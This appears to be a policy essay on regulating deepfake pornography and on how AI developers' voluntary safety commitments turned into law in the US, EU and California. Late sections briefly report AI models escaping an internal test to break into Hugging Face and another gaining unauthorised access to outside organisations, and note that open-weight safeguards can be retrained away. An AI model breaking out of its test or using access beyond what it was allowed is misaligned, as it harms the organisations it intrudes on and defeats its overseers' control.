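*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the best measurement of the law's early effect. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake sites, shut down after a service provider cut it off. The researchers tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They predicted how active each deepfake section would have been without these two events, based on other pornographic sections of the same site, then compared the prediction with actual activity.

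| Forum and section | Posts per week, compared with prediction | Newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 |
| Forum B, AI-generated | +103 | +11 |
| Forum B, fakes | +17 (not significant) | – |
| Forum B, celebrities | -65 (not significant) | – |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | – |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro concluded that the two events moved activity elsewhere without reducing it. But migration alone can hardly explain the size of the increase. MrDeepfakes had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Forum A gained more than five times that number, though the sites may count posts differently. Another possible cause is that AI image tools kept improving in 2025, which would have increased deepfake posts more than other pornography regardless of what Congress did.

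The study has other weaknesses. Activity on Forum A began to rise in March, before the House vote, and a result like the one for 4chan would arise by chance one time in ten. The study is still good evidence that passing a law and losing a major site did not suppress the activity. It does not show the effect of prosecutions or removal duties, because its data end before either began.

Medeiros and colleagues found that many forum members knew about the laws and discussed them but were mostly unconcerned. Some did move their image sharing to private encrypted groups that they thought the American law did not cover.

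### Removal duties and the Grok case

Since 19 May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this requirement and sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain if a platform ignores their request.

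An earlier experiment on X, cited in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), suggests why a legal duty might matter. Researchers reported images as nonconsensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks, but it quickly removed images they reported as copyright violations. American copyright law has given platforms a strong reason to act on such notices since 1998, and the Take It Down Act gives victims of nonconsensual intimate images a similar power. A victim still has to find the image first, and other people may have copied it by then.

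Grok made the problem much larger by combining several steps into one. Fontana and colleagues explain that someone previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and then post it elsewhere. On X, a user could do all of this with a single public reply. After xAI introduced image editing in December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced millions of sexualised images of real people, including children.

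Regulators responded quickly. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. By 15 January, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission and Britain's privacy regulator also opened investigations.

The limits on Grok did not stop the practice. Fontana and colleagues collected a roughly random sample of public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it had generated an image. About 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent, and the rate did not fall during the period. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The researchers recommended safeguards that assess a whole conversation instead of one request at a time.

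Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics had found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images from the last week of December. That figure is not comparable with the 3%, because it included anyone wearing little, whether or not they were real or had consented. Abuse probably fell a great deal after January, but these numbers don't show by how much.

The formal investigation has been much slower than X's response. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, with no finding, and had been narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site or internet providers to block it. These threats and the public outcry seem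 to have changed X's conduct within days, although Ofcom has imposed no penalty. Ofcom has also warned that current law restricts action against chatbots that are not part of a social network, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

### App stores, payment firms and "nudify" apps

Many casual users rely on "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs and take no skill to use. Apple and Google ban these apps, yet both have sold them. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* reported. The city attorney cited California law against knowingly helping to create such images. According to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), the city attorney also wrote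 that both companies had known for almost a year that they were processing payments for illegal purchases. Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

Many other nudify apps remained in Apple's and Google's app stores. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) describes a test, published in October, that used four accounts registered to a fictional 13-year-old boy. Both stores blocked the most obvious search terms, but each account could still download dozens of nudify apps, for a total of 135. Parental controls made no difference. Apps that Apple or Google later removed kept working on phones that already had them. In December, Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) cited a *Wired* investigation that had found a network of more than 400 apps capable of making deepfakes.

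The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, but these totals overstate the trade in deepfakes because they include ordinary uses such as photo editing. The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue, of which Apple and Google take a commission, although Sherman, who works for the campaign group UltraViolet, described it as the two companies' own revenue.

Mixed uses make the rule harder to enforce. A developer can submit a harmless photo editor for review and add the forbidden feature afterwards, which Apple calls "bait-and-switch". Apple tightened its rules against hidden features three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment.

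Lawmakers face the same difficulty defining a nudify tool. Britain plans to ban them, but Burton notes doubts in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X* about whether the ban would cover a general system such as Grok. Minnesota has already passed a ban, and xAI sued in July to block it. Techdirt objected that the law covers images of the inner thigh and applies even if the person shown has consented. In September a judge ruled against xAI, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue.

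Payment firms and hosting sites have also acted. Mainstream payment firms withdrew from Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, which then turned to cryptocurrency. In May 2025 Civitai removed models designed to imitate real people. Medeiros and colleagues found that posts about tools and files on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and suggested that some sharing had moved there. Their data begin in June, so they could not compare activity before and after the removal.

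### Models that run on a personal computer

Some open-weight image models are small enough to run on a home computer. Users can remove any safeguards by retraining the model, and nobody else sees their prompts. They don't need an account, an app store or a payment firm. Three quarters of the requests for tools and files that Medeiros and colleagues found on 4chan were for the means to make images independently. Police may find the images if someone shares them or if officers search the computer for another reason, but making an image in private leaves almost no trace outside the computer.

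Running a model still takes some skill, and people who lack it have trouble getting others to help. Of 17,702 requests on 4chan for an image, only 62 received one. Those who got nothing had to give up, pay for an app or learn to run a model themselves.

Advice from experienced users probably made it easier to start, just as relatives' help did for Russian VPN users. Among 71 named users who started posting images they had made during the study, 40 had previously exchanged messages with someone who shared tools or advice. This does not prove that the advice led them to post, since keen newcomers may simply ask more questions. American law covers platforms that host the images and people who publish them, but not most of those who teach the methods or distribute the tools.

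### Have chokepoints reduced casual use?

Grok provides the best evidence that AI tools can be regulated by enforcement. One company changed the tool for all its users within days, and anyone whose request is now blocked must again find another tool and post the result separately. Many people who acted on a whim or to amuse their friends will not bother. Studies of forums cannot detect this effect because they follow people committed enough to join one, and so miss, for example, a teenager who tries an app once and stops.

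Results from the app stores are much less encouraging. San Francisco's letters named 13 listings, while the Tech Transparency Project found 135 apps three months later. If nudify apps follow the pattern of Britain's piracy blocks, removing a few at a time will achieve little. These apps may be easier to suppress than piracy sites in one respect. Unlike a film, which is worth the same from any source, a sexual image of a classmate loses some of its value to someone who wanted to show off if everyone around him regards it as abuse.

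Apple and Google have hardly used their control over the apps in their stores. They review every app, know who developed it and can stop its payments. Yet both base age ratings on developers' own descriptions, and both showed advertisements for nudify apps to test accounts set up as a 13-year-old's. The continued presence of nudify apps in their stores is weak evidence that the rule is unenforceable, because neither company has enforced it consistently.

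## Voluntary commitments by AI developers and the laws that followed

The companies that build frontier models have much more reputation to lose than the anonymous members of a deepfake forum. There are perhaps a dozen of these companies, journalists and regulators watch them closely, and their researchers attend the same conferences and often move from one company to another. They are close to the kind of community in which Lessig expected norms to work best, so if norms can restrain anyone who works with AI, they should restrain these companies.

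### The norm against editing heritable genes

Biologists have already tried to restrain a powerful technique by agreement. Since 2012 the gene-editing method CRISPR has made it fairly cheap to alter an embryo's genes, and a child born from that embryo could pass the change on to descendants. In December 2015 an international summit organised by American, British and Chinese scientific academies concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until researchers had solved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Many laboratories and fertility clinics had most of the necessary skills, but only one team is publicly known to have gone ahead.

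In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter, and his university dismissed him. A third gene-edited child had been born by December 2019, when a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

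Laws in many countries supported the norm. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant documents prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it. The US Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. Chinese rules from 2003 also forbade the procedure but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally. China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime in 2021. The breach therefore happened where the law was relatively weak, although one case cannot show that a stronger law would have prevented it.

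Several American scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was planning. Some told him they disapproved, but none alerted the public. A norm can make people disapprove of an act without making them report it, which is why the newer AI laws protect whistleblowers.

Biologists also gave up little by following the norm. Most couples who want to avoid passing on a disease can have their embryos screened instead, and a scientist who broke the norm could expect to lose funding and a career, so in the compliance condition b was small and n was large. By contrast, an AI developer that holds back a model may give up billions of dollars. Even the gene-editing norm has come under pressure since investors took an interest. In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, a start-up whose backers include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was working towards editing embryos and had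 considered doing so in countries that might allow it. The company said it would first study whether the procedure could be safe.

### GPT-2 and the White House commitments

OpenAI tried to establish a norm of cautious publication in February 2019. It announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay depended on nobody else repeating the work, but two young researchers from Brown University published their own model of the same size in August, using an estimated $50,000 of computing.

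In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The government set up no monitoring or penalties.

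Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications for evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. OpenAI had the highest score, 83.3%, and Apple the lowest, 13.3%. The median was 50%.

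| Group | Companies | Average score | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% | 19.5 |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | 6 | 74.4% | 6.9 |
| Other signatories | 10 | 40.7% | 11.4 |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% | 15.6 |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% | 6.4 |

A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no public evidence, so the scores may understate what companies did in private. This matters most for the security of model weights, because describing defences publicly can help a thief. Eleven companies scored zero on that promise, and the average was 17%. Scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws averaged 34.4%. Secrecy justifies a low score much less well there, because a reward attracts nobody unless people know about it.

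Some scores are also too generous, because companies that make no images or audio could receive up to four points for labelling such material. Excluding those four points would lower a company's score from 15 out of 30 (50%) to 11 out of 26 (42%).

The study cannot show that the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had commercial reasons to do so anyway, and the study did not compare signatories with companies that had made no promises. The results suggest that companies most reliably did what took little effort and was easy for outsiders to see.

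### The Seoul commitments and their conditions

The promises made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more precise. Sixteen companies, later 20, agreed to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Each company would state in its framework which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The research group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, so about 40% of the signatories had not complied, even though the promise had a deadline and anyone could check whether it had been kept.

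Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company follows it. *Beyond the Binary* noted that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publicly assessing them against its own framework, though the framework had not promised a public assessment. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its promises. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades developers on safety more broadly, gave none of the eight companies in its winter 2025 index a grade above C+.

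Companies have also made their promises depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 pledge to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures were inadequate. The company no longer thought it made sense to bind itself while its competitors pressed ahead. These changes fit Bicchieri's account of norms, because AI developers had stopped expecting their competitors to hold back.

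### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, though the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

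The developers that signed the text promise to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promise to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On open-weight models, they only acknowledge that people can remove safeguards and that this risk needs attention. The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

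Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit each company's role and allow the public to verify them. The Paris Call does little about precision. It does better on verification, since the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make companies easier to compare. But it sets no deadline for publishing them, so nobody can say when a company has failed to comply.

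### What one company's delay achieves

Three weeks later Anthropic, one of the signatories, took the much more expensive step of delaying its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He said the delay was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

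Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is only about 5% to 7% of the delay, largely because other developers can continue training. A pause by the leading developer delays the first appearance of a new ability by at most the length of the pause or the closest competitor's lag, whichever is shorter. If that competitor is two weeks behind, a pause of either six weeks or six months delays the ability by at most two weeks. The estimate does not measure everything Anthropic hoped to gain, since better security could prevent a theft of weights whatever its competitors do.

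If every leading developer paused for six weeks, the delay would be close to six weeks. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

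The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because executives can favour the same policy without agreeing on anything, but the legal threat is still real. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price, rejecting its defence that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. An AI company may generally postpone its own model, as Anthropic did, but it runs a legal risk if it promises to wait for as long as its competitors do. Norms among competitors depend on that kind of mutual assurance. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

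A government rule largely avoids this problem because companies can follow it without having to agree with each other.

### The EU's code of practice and its first requests

The European Union's AI Act gives developers' promises legal weight through a code of practice. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and respect copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce the dangers, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The code, published in July 2025, has three chapters on how to meet these requirements. Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to a framework much like those promised in Seoul. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.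 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks, and the Commission can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) adds that the office can require a company to withdraw a model from the market.

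The AI Office used its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. He described the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to dozens of companies.

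OpenAI had to answer for its models breaking into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic for one of its models gaining unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

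Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. One likely difficulty is that the Act concerns models a company has placed on the European market, while OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test.

Staffing is another weakness. The unit that evaluates models had 36 employees when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Still, 36 people for a few dozen companies is about one each, a far higher ratio than any police force has. The chance of detection could therefore be high if the staff have the skills to understand what they find. By early December the office had apparently not fined anyone under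 these powers.

### California's SB 53

California went further in turning companies' promises into law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Developers must also describe in the framework how they secure unreleased model weights, according to the National Law Review, so the law requires some disclosure on the subject where Wang and colleagues found the least evidence.

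The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously injured. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in that much every 13 minutes, so it would probably worry more about an investigation or losing its reputation than about the fine.

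*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design the precautions but gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The evidence collected should help lawmakers write better rules later. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law lets a company choose and change its own safety plan, and mainly requires the company to be honest about the plan and follow it.

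This gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company commits to six weeks of outside testing before every release, and another says it will test "as appropriate". If both release a model after two weeks, only the first has clearly broken its framework. This is less of a problem under the EU's approach because the Act itself sets duties that every provider must meet.

The reporting rule has already missed an important case. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law covers a loss of control only if it causes injury or, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, major property damage. A near miss can therefore go unreported even though it may be the best warning of a later disaster. By early December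 the attorney general had apparently brought no public case under the law.

### Preparing the law or giving way to competition

The history of safety frameworks supports the view that norms prepare the way for law. Anthropic voluntarily published one in September 2023, sixteen companies promised in 2024 to write one, and California made them compulsory for large developers from 2026. Because companies had already shown that the frameworks were practical, they could hardly call a legal requirement impossible. The White House commitments were also meant to last only until regulation covered the same subjects. Gene editing followed a similar course in China, which created a crime with its own penalty after the first serious breach of the scientific consensus.

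Sceptics can answer that companies also used their influence to keep the law mild. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied against them. Competition between countries may weaken laws just as competition between companies weakens promises. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The amendment that delayed these rules also tightened the law in one respect, by prohibiting AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

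How hard each promise is to keep explains much of this record. Publishing a framework or a list of known risks takes some staff time, and most of the leading developers do it. A company that stops work on a model can lose its lead, and the promises to stop became conditional or disappeared within three years. Legislators have mostly made the easier promises compulsory. SB 53 requires a developer to stop training a dangerous model only if the developer's own framework includes that commitment, and the American government's review of new frontier models is voluntary and exempts open-weight ones. Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company may still make a large sacrifice when no law requires it, but also that one company's sacrifice does little for everyone else.

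The main exception is the AI Office's power to order a model off the European market, which it has not used. When the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, it relied on export controls, and safety commitments played no part.
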